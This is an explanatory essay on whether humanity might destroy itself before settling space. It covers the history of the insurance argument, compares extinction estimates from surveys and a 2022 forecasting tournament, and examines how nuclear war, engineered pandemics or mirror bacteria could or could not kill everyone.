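# Will humanity destroy itself before it spreads beyond Earth? The odds of extinction and the case for settling space

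## What does it mean for humanity to destroy itself before it spreads beyond Earth?

Everyone depends on Earth, including the few people who live in orbit. Some scientists, philosophers and entrepreneurs worry that a large enough disaster could therefore kill everyone, and that weapons developed from the same science as rockets might cause one. They conclude that people should settle other worlds as insurance. Critics answer that the danger is smaller than it sounds, or that a settlement would do little about it. The two sides disagree partly because people use a few words loosely.

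### Extinction, existential catastrophe and collapse

Extinction means the death of every human being, though some forecasting studies count a population below 5,000 as extinct. An existential catastrophe is a wider category that includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even with billions of people living under it. Civilizational collapse is the loss of industry and large-scale social order, with survivors who may or may not rebuild. It is an existential catastrophe only if they never rebuild, so a terrible collapse followed by recovery three centuries later would not count.

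Confusing extinction with existential catastrophe changes the odds. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century is 1 in 6. That figure includes futures in which people survive, but under permanent tyranny or after a collapse from which civilization never recovers. If, purely for illustration, half of Ord's probability came from those futures, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 12. The remedies may also differ, since a town on Mars might outlive a plague on Earth, but it is much less clear what it could do about a tyranny that also had rockets.

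### Natural and self-inflicted dangers

Humanity would destroy itself only if the catastrophe came from human action or technology, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or uncontrolled AI. Asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes are natural dangers, so they do not count. The distinction is a little blurred, since anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could in principle push one towards it.

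The distinction between natural and human-made dangers matters because there is far more evidence about the natural ones. Humans have survived some 200,000 years of natural hazards, which suggests that hazards capable of killing everyone are rare. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and newer technologies have almost no track record. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan described how slowly people recognize the dangers they create. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators, in the 1920s, but scientists discovered only in 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone understood what a large nuclear war would do to the whole planet. Sagan thought people had probably created other dangers that they hadn't yet discovered. His examples support that view, but people did respond to the CFC discovery, and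 a worldwide ban on making the gases was taking effect fifteen years later.

### Danger over time, and danger in two places at once

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the extinction hazard stayed at 1% per century, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred centuries and roughly a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper about looking for alien civilizations, concludes that any fixed chance of extinction per unit of time makes extinction inevitable in the end. This follows mathematically, but the paper also supposes that the rate would grow with technology, or at least not fall, which is a guess about history that one can reasonably doubt.

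If the rate falls fast enough, humanity could have a good chance of surviving indefinitely. This hope underlies the phrase "time of perils", a supposed period of high extinction risk followed by lasting low risk for those who survive it. Sagan imagined this sequence on many planets. A species discovers the laws of nature and gains the power to save and take lives on a vast scale. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish. In this account, civilizations survive through restraint, and spaceflight plays no part.

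A correlated risk is a danger that, if it strikes one settlement, is more likely to strike the others too. Suppose two settlements each have a 1 in 100 chance of destruction in a given century. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If whatever destroys one always destroys the other, the chance is still 1 in 100, and the second settlement adds no safety. Real cases fall in between. A settlement's value as insurance therefore depends on a conditional probability, which *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) states as the probability that people elsewhere carry on, given that Earth has lost its population for good. A settlement could run smoothly for decades and still do badly on that measure, because a war that emptied Earth might also involve the settlement, or a disease that did so might arrive on the last ship.

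### What counts as spreading out

Dispersal is the spread of humanity to places far enough apart that one disaster need not reach them all. The settlements must also be able to survive without supplies from Earth. The crew of a Moon base that relied on such supplies would be hundreds of thousands of kilometres from any war or plague on Earth, but a disaster that stopped the deliveries would eventually kill them too. Their stores and improvised repairs would keep them alive only until they needed something they could not make, perhaps a pump seal, a computer chip or a drug.

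*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* distinguishes scientific exploration, residence that supports itself financially, and a population that can continue independently. A station with regular supplies can succeed at science or business without being a refuge from collapse on Earth. Distance from Earth protects people only against some dangers, and only if they have their own reserves and can replace what wears out without help from Earth. Even *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), which envisions self-replicating industry rapidly transforming Mars, concedes that colonies there would not be enough to make humans a multi-planet species, because they would depend on Earth. Becoming a multi-planet species would take a large population that does not.

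For this question, spreading beyond Earth means establishing an independent settlement, one whose people could survive, have children and renew their equipment if supplies from Earth stopped for good. Growing their own food would not be enough. The settlement would not have to hold a large part of Earth's population, because the insurance argument concerns the survival of the species. Most people alive at the time of a disaster would gain nothing personally from the settlement.

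In a middle case, a base with several years of stores and a way home might wait out a disaster from which Earth recovers quickly, and its crew could then return to help. This would make it a limited refuge, where a refuge is a place, on Earth or elsewhere, prepared so that some people survive and can rebuild. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) proposes a store of data on the Moon for restarting civilization, but says that success depends on how self-sufficient the early settlements are, or how well they work as refuges. Settlers would need spacecraft, energy, manufacturing and critical resources before the archive could help them much.

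### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case for settling space as insurance runs as follows.

1. While humanity lives on one planet, a single disaster could kill everyone.
2. The chance of such a disaster is too large to ignore.
3. Independent settlements beyond Earth would survive some of the disasters that could kill everyone on Earth.
4. Therefore humanity should build independent settlements.

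How likely a disaster is (step 2) does not determine how much a settlement would protect against it (step 3). An asteroid that hit Earth would almost certainly leave Mars unharmed, so a settlement there would give excellent protection, but asteroids large enough to kill everyone are very rare. Some writers rank uncontrolled AI among the most likely causes of extinction, but a system able to kill everyone on Earth might also be able to reach Mars. Adding up the risks from every possible cause of extinction therefore overstates the benefit of settling space.

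Advocates sometimes write as if step 3 covered everything. *The Ĝ Infrared Search* calls a self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars a "lifeboat" that could repopulate Earth after any disaster. But it lists the dangers such a colony would immunize humanity against as war confined to one planet, climate change, and asteroid or comet impact. It leaves out a manufactured plague, though it gives one as a possible cause of extinction.

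Someone could accept steps 1 to 3 and still reasonably reject the conclusion in step 4, because a settlement also has to be ready in time and be a better use of effort than protecting people on Earth. If building it creates new risks of catastrophe, those must be subtracted from the benefit, as *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* argues.

### Where the idea came from

People began linking space travel to human survival nearly seventy years before 1980, the date popular histories sometimes give. "A Hopeful Future for Mankind," which the former State Department official Louis Halle published in the journal *Foreign Affairs* that year, argued that colonies in space would keep humanity safe if nuclear war came.

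Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, worked out much of the basic theory of rocket flight. An article of 1911–12 in his *Selected Works* (2006) has a section on how rockets will save humanity from calamities that await the Earth. He feared an explosion of the planet's hot interior and the impact of a rock several kilometres across, which astronomers might not see coming. In such a case, he wrote, the rocket "will save the seed of mankind". He also made the central argument for dispersal, that a single comet could hardly kill all the creatures living in habitats around the Sun. He thought a fatal comet extraordinarily improbable, but added that it might come tomorrow or in trillions of years.

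Tsiolkovsky may not have been first either, since thinkers in Russian cosmism, a philosophical movement of his time, also saw space as an escape from extinction. The American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had a similar idea independently. In January 1918 he wrote about a "last migration" of the human race to the stars and put the manuscript in a friend's safe. By his own later account, quoted by Centauri Dreams, a note on the inner envelope suggested that only an optimist should read it.

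Tsiolkovsky's catastrophes were mostly natural, but Halle was not the first to offer space as protection against self-destruction either. *Securing Adjustable Climate*, an essay in the Avery Review, recounts that the physicist Freeman Dyson made this argument in *The Futurist* in December 1969. Dyson proposed "isolated city states floating in the void" as the answer to extinction by nuclear war, and he thought little of Mars because it would not add much living space. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported on a Princeton meeting where another physicist, Gerald Feinberg, said that space colonies would provide "insurance for the continuity of the human race" in a world under threat from nuclear war and pollution. The nuclear version of the argument was at least ten years old by the time Halle put it in front of people who worked on foreign policy.

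Space-settlement groups such as the L5 Society, named after a stable orbital position favoured by colony planners, promoted space settlement as an answer to overpopulation and nuclear war. According to an account by Westwick quoted in The Space Review, this sense of impending crisis helped lead to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s.

Sagan wrote the sentence that people now quote most, "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring", and his reason was survival. He was referring to asteroid and comet impacts, which he said would endanger every planetary society in the long run, so the remark gives no reason to hurry. In the pages that follow, he extended the argument to self-destruction. He noted that the same technology had made humanity able, within the same few centuries, to wipe itself out and to travel to other planets,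 and that self-sufficient communities on many worlds would insulate the species from catastrophe.

He called this a cheap insurance policy that would not even require the spacefaring nations to double their space budgets. But the asteroid landings and Mars bases he expected to follow soon would not preserve humanity if Earth were lost. That would take self-sufficient communities, a much larger undertaking for which he gave no cost.

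The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history". He thought that if people act wisely, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. Peter Singer, writing for Common Dreams (2021), reads Parfit's "next few centuries" as the time humans may need before they can live independently of Earth. In a later volume, Parfit said that spreading through the galaxy could end the risks to human survival. This is a stronger claim than Sagan's because it makes dispersal the way out of the time of perils. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that we are not.

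In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the *Daily Telegraph* that he doubted humanity would last another thousand years unless it spread into space.

Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002, has made spreading beyond Earth a corporate goal. The Deccan Herald quotes him describing a Mars colony as "life insurance of life collectively". On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he spoke of a race to make Mars self-sufficient before a nuclear war, a meteor or a slow decline into old age ends civilization on Earth. Musk is right to ask for self-sufficiency and not merely a landing, but a self-sufficient colony would not protect equally against all three dangers. A city on Mars would escape the meteor, and it might escape the war if nobody thought it worth attacking. But its settlers would come from the same societies whose birth rates worry him, and moving to Mars would not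 in itself lead them to have more children.

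## How likely do scholars and forecasters think extinction is?

The argument for settling space as insurance depends on extinction being likely enough to worry about. Published estimates for this century range from almost zero to almost certain. When researchers have asked groups of specialists or forecasters, the median estimates of the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 have ranged from 1% to 19%. Many of the higher figures people cite are for something other than extinction, and one famous figure was never meant as an estimate.

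### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a three-year study of threats to health in this century. Its co-chair Natalia Kanem said that two of them, nuclear war leading to famine and the malicious use of AI, carry a "non-zero risk of human extinction". For the odds, the commission used forecasts from a 2022 tournament, which predate ChatGPT. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reported that superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions) had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI specialists had put it at 3%.

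Some people in the AI industry have recently given much higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. That is over three times what the AI specialists gave for the whole century. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has spoken of a 20% chance of "annihilation". Of the three, only Hubinger both gave a time frame and specified that everyone would die. Many experts give no time frame, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment.

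Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such percentages and that a number makes a guess sound scientific. This is fair, though a confident answer of "zero" has no data behind it either. The article also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half and shows how easily the figures change in retelling.

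AI researchers as a group are less worried than Hubinger, even when asked about a broader outcome. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from people attending an event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was around 50%.

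### Earlier estimates

The best-known pessimistic figure comes from the astronomer Martin Rees. In *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*, he wrote that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty that our present civilisation on Earth will survive" to 2100. People usually retell this as even odds that humanity survives the century, as Yetman (2026) does in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*. But civilisation could collapse and still leave a billion people alive, so Rees's figure is not an estimate of the odds of extinction.

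The Stern Review (2006), a study of the economics of climate change for the British government, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which compounds to about 9.5% over a century. Its economists thought the welfare of future people should count for less than that of people alive today only because future people might never exist. They chose 0.1% to represent this possibility in their model, though people sometimes quote it as if it came from a study of the risk.

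In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks for their best guess at the chance of human extinction before 2100. The median answer was 19%. The median estimates by cause were 5% each for AI and nanotechnology weapons, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. Participants also gave a 5% chance of AI killing at least a billion people, so they seem to have thought that an AI that killed that many would go on to kill everyone. The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution.

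In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord also broke down his 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe by cause. He gave 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He put all natural dangers together at 1 in 10,000. These are his judgements after reviewing the research, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. AI accounts for more than half of the total, so anyone who thinks Ord greatly overestimated that risk would also put the total much lower.

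### The 2022 tournament

Ord's table was one person's opinion. Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock wanted to know whether many experts would agree with it, so they and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, whom Tetlock's earlier research had identified by their accuracy on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. The other 80 were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or extinction risk in general.

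Karger described the procedure in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their numbers. The organizers next merged these into mixed teams, and everyone revised again. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could revise one last time. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, and wrote more than five million words.

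Paying people for accuracy was harder, because no one who correctly predicted extinction could collect a prize. For dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and they scored higher the closer those predictions were. They could also win prizes for good written arguments. The organizers counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction.

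In the tournament described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The groups therefore differed sixfold about extinction but only about twofold about catastrophe. Much of their disagreement must have been about whether a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would go on to kill everyone else.

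Both groups rated AI the most likely single cause of extinction. AI experts gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. For nuclear war, nuclear experts gave about 0.5% and superforecasters 0.074%. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.13%), but only about a fifth as likely to kill everyone. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, also reports a superforecaster median of 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens. That figure deserves less weight because it comes from a single survey after the tournament. The organizers had kept the question out of the debates because funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

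Both groups put the risk of extinction from natural dangers such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Karger took their agreement here, where they had a historical record to work from, as evidence that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. Nearly all of the extinction risk in these forecasts therefore comes from human activity.

The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural dangers add up to less than half of their 1% estimate for extinction from any cause. Medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, and participants may have set some probability aside for dangers not on the list. But people may also be bad at keeping very small probabilities consistent.

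Individuals differed far more than the group medians suggest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* lists the nonzero answers as annual rates. Converted back to total risk through 2100, the middle 90% of these answers range from about 1 in 100,000 to almost 1 in 2.

### Why debate did not change minds

The organizers had expected months of argument to bring the two groups closer together, but neither group moved much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants looked for support for what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will ever check the answer. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how worried others would be.

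The first observation is weak evidence, because someone who believes dangerous AI is decades away should make that pattern of forecasts. The second is stronger evidence, because it shows that people misjudged the opinions of colleagues they had argued with for months.

The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people from the two extremes. The worried half put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptical half at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger thought they understood each other's arguments well by the end, but their estimates hardly converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the disagreement, but even the best one they found would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

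The two sides disagreed mostly about timing. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried). Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the worried group saw a 40% chance. These outcomes included extinction, but also disasters that killed half of humanity and left the survivors much worse off. The sceptics' 0.1% therefore reflected their view that the trouble would come later, rather than a belief that AI was safe.

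### The estimates side by side

| Who and when | Event | Period | Chance | Extinction alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Rees, 2003 | Present civilization does not survive | To 2100 | 50% or more | No |
| Stern Review, 2006 | Extinction, as a modelling assumption | Each year | 0.1% | Yes, but not an estimate |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% | Yes |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 1 in 6 | No |
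| Tournament, 2022 | Population below 5,000 | To 2100 | Experts 6%, superforecasters 1% | Yes |
| Tournament, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | To 2100 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 9% | No |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI brings population below 5,000 | To 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | Yes, AI only |
| Tournament, 2022 | Nuclear war brings population below 5,000 | To 2100 | Nuclear experts 0.5%, superforecasters 0.074% | Yes, nuclear only |
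| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% | No |
| Follow-up with extreme groups, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | To 2100 | Worried 25%, sceptics 0.1% | No |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI goes "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% | No |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | "Annihilation" by AI | Not stated | 20% | Unclear |
| Harvard audience, 2026 paper | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | About 50% | No |
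| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% | Yes, AI only |

Only three rows cover extinction from any cause, and one of them, the Stern figure, is not an estimate. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* notes that some academic studies of existential hazards likewise assess global catastrophes that fall short of extinction. In a 2024 study, for example, nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of a "nuclear catastrophe" by 2045, meaning the death of at least 10 million people, or about 0.1% of humanity.

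The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. The Harvard audience gave a median ten times that of the AI researchers. Part of the difference may come from the two years of AI progress between the surveys, or from the word "unimpeded", which the Harvard researchers had added to the question. But people who go to a public event about AI destroying humanity are probably more worried than average, and the same must have been true of the Oxford conference. In the 2022 tournament, many of the experts came from the effective altruism community, where extinction risk is a central concern. People often start studying extinction risk because they already think it is high, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

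How a question is worded can matter even more. The tournament's organizers also surveyed members of the public about extinction by 2100. When they asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, more than a million times lower. People seem to give a small round percentage when they mean "unlikely".

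This affects experts too. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. A different set of respondents, asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the wording must have affected one or both medians. Karger conceded that nobody yet knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's extinction figures could be too high or too low.

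### Are the forecasters any good?

Nobody can score an extinction forecast, so the best available test is how accurately the same people answer questions that resolve sooner. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate on these, and both had done much better than the public. But the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or one that assumed nothing would change. Those rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends.

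This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over experts. Superforecasters know less about each field, so the case depends on their being more accurate, and on these questions they were not. The most accurate participants also didn't lean towards high or low estimates of extinction risk, as the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. It did so in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had on average given a 9.7% chance to what actually happened, against 24.6% from the experts. (Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, which advanced more slowly than they expected.)

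By the forecasters' own reasoning, faster progress should raise their estimates, though it does not prove that AI is more dangerous. Some of the superforecasters answered a survey after the tournament, in which they had given AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. When the survey asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, their estimate rose to 1%. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' low estimate thus rested partly on a belief that AI would develop slowly, which now looks wrong.

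Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, instead supports lower estimates. The superforecasters who scored best put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%. The best-scoring AI experts put it at 0.24%, far below the 3% estimate from AI experts as a whole. If people who predict others' forecasts well also predict events well, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But the top group of AI experts had only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, which may show only that they are a small community whose members talk to each other a lot.

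More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. The results may help to show who understands AI, but the questions are not about extinction, which would take events that are historically very rare or have never happened, as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species*. Even if humanity survives to 2100, that will not settle the argument between the two groups. The superforecasters gave survival a 99% chance and the experts gave it 94%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1.

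## Could a disaster of our own making kill everyone?

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed less about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity than about whether it would go on to kill everyone. One way to examine that disagreement is to trace each danger from its cause to the death of the last person and look for the step least likely to happen.

### The last survivors

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill them all by any known means. He points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.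 A disaster would have to spare fewer than about one person in 1.6 million to bring the population below 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction.

This arithmetic is a little too optimistic, because survivors also have to find one another. If one person in 10,000 lived and the deaths were spread evenly, a city of a million would have a hundred survivors and many small towns would have none. But real disasters are uneven and tend to miss whole communities on remote islands, in high valleys or at Antarctic stations, whose members already know each other and how to live where they are.

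The more such communities there are, the less likely it is that separate causes will kill them all. Suppose there are a hundred, and each has a 95% chance of dying out for reasons of its own. The chance that all hundred die out is about 0.6%. If a single cause would either kill all of them or spare all of them, the chance is 95%. A believable extinction scenario therefore needs something that reaches every group, which is the problem of correlated risk again, this time on one planet.

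Food stores also last longer when there are fewer people. Stocks that would feed everyone for four months would feed 1% of the population for 33 years, so spoilage would become a problem long before the food ran out. People's immune systems differ too. Some people carry a gene variant that makes them almost immune to the most common strains of HIV. Epidemics brought by Europeans killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, according to research that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, but millions of people survived diseases their ancestors had never encountered.

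According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit, leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and defeat their efforts to understand and respond to it before it could cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that each step from accident to extinction needs its own argument. For example, good evidence that a war would cause famine does not show that the famine would reach everyone.

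Even if enough people survived a disaster to sustain a population, they might still face a high risk of extinction because they would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, according to the RAND study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). That worry is reasonable, but extinction would then require a second catastrophe.

### Nuclear war

In 1958, after an exercise simulating nuclear war, an adviser to President Eisenhower wrote that "life on the planet might be extinguished". He did not say how, and scientists did not identify the most important mechanism until the early 1980s.

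The explosions in a nuclear war would kill a small part of humanity. In the largest scenario that researchers now commonly model, 4,400 warheads kill about 360 million people directly. The greater danger is smoke from burning cities and industrial areas. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that rises into the stratosphere, above the rain, spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) puts the soot from a war between India and Pakistan at 5 million tonnes or more, and the soot from a war between the United States and Russia at up to 150 million tonnes. Research described in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) suggests that the larger war could cool the planet at least as much as the coldest part of the last ice age.

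Cold, darkness and drought would then damage harvests. Even the 5-million-tonne case would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year, much more than any natural dip on record. PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable* reports another set of simulations, in which annual maize production fell by 7% after a regional war and by 80% after a global one.

Robock and colleagues estimate that about 6 billion people would starve after the largest war. They assume that international trade stops and that people finish their stored food within months. They also assume that people adapt by wasting no food, eating half of the livestock in the first year and then eating much of the grain that would have fed animals. Such a famine would be the worst event in human history, but well over a billion people would survive.

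Many of those people would be in the Southern Hemisphere. In the simulations behind the famine estimate, Australia could still grow enough wheat to feed its population. Judging by the figures in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, New Zealand's crop yields would fall to about 39% of normal, but the country normally produces far more food than its people eat. Both countries would have to cope with refugees and the loss of imported fuel and machinery.

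The crop models could be wrong, since until recently nobody had grown food under these conditions to check them. Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers with the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. In the tropical chamber, at 18 to 20°C, wheat yielded about 60% of the global average, and the other two crops appeared to do about as well as usual. In the temperate chamber the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, which the models had not predicted. Farmers could still gather some of the fallen wheat by hand, which might well be enough to feed a village but not a large industrial country. The experiment used only a few pots, so the exact yields are unreliable.

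Scientists disagree most about the first part of the chain. According to Ross, university researchers mostly expect severe cooling, while scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories doubt that enough soot would rise so high. Both groups largely agree that the planet would cool substantially if it did. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) does not side with either group, and finds that the greatest uncertainties are how modern cities would burn and how people would respond. Its example of a plausible large war uses 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the 150-million-tonne scenario.

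Other omissions make the famine estimates too low. Robock and colleagues note that their models leave out fallout, damage to the ozone layer, and the loss of fertilizer, seeds, transport and public order. Some of these would be terrible, but not all of them would matter for extinction. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a regional war would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, spread over a century.

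Resolving the dispute about soot could change the estimated death toll by billions, but it has little bearing on whether anyone would survive. The weakest step in the argument for extinction is from a famine that kills most people to one that kills everyone. Vermeer's team considered the use of all the world's roughly 12,000 warheads and concluded that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and that there were too few weapons to contaminate all the world's farmland. The cooling would also fade within about a decade, so coastal and tropical groups would have to survive some very bad years rather than a permanent freeze.

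### Engineered pathogens

A pathogen multiplies as it spreads, so a small release could in principle reach billions of people. To cause extinction, it would have to infect almost everyone and kill almost everyone it infected, or make them infertile. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural disease could do this. The 1918 influenza spread around the world but killed only 1% to 5% of the population. Infectious disease has contributed to just 3.7% of known species extinctions since 1500.

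High lethality tends to limit a disease's spread, because people who become gravely ill at once meet few others and a frightening death rate makes everyone else take precautions. A long incubation period, during which people feel well but can infect others, would weaken both effects. Some researchers therefore worry about a "stealth" pandemic that reaches most of humanity before anyone notices it. They think it would most likely come from a modified organism, released by accident or on purpose.

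But a long incubation period only helps a disease reach communities that have visitors. Once the deaths began, every community still uninfected would have a strong reason to keep strangers out, and history suggests some would succeed. In 1918 American Samoa closed its ports and had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

Vermeer's team thought that designers could probably make a pathogen nearly 100% lethal, but still saw isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction, because someone would have to find those communities and infect or kill them. The Sociable reports that the RAND researchers could not determine whether an AI-assisted pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

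Very few people would want to kill every human. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve-agent attacks and tried to make a weapon from anthrax, wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. If it had somehow succeeded, it would have left roughly as many people as Vermeer thinks could revive the species.

### Mirror bacteria

A more recent worry is mirror bacteria, which might not need contact between people to spread. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, as left and right hands do. Living things build their proteins mostly from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. No such organism exists, but chemists have made some of the component molecules.

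Biologists used to think mirror life's incompatibility with ordinary life made it safer. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Ed Regis and George Church proposed it in their book *Regenesis* as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms. In 2024 a group of leading scientists argued that this incompatibility would make mirror life dangerous, and called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to respond to reversed ones. The predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to eat mirror bacteria.

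Without an effective immune response, a human body would be a warm, nutrient-rich place for mirror bacteria to grow. *Microbial Primer* therefore argues that they would be extremely dangerous even without toxins or the other usual means of causing disease. Animals and plants would face the same problem. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* found in computer simulations that existing antibiotics bound less well to the mirror versions of their targets, so these drugs might not help much either.

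Isolation might not protect survivors from mirror bacteria, which could live in soil, water, crops and wild animals. Birds could carry the bacteria to an island even if its people turned away every ship. People who hid for two years might come out to find the land infected and their crops dying.

Nobody knows how much harm mirror bacteria would do. They would need nutrients they could digest, and nobody has tested how quickly they would grow in the wild. Some plants and animals might resist them, and a few thousand survivors would not need many kinds of food. Nobody has yet built a living cell, mirrored or otherwise, from non-living matter, and experts disagree about how long that will take.

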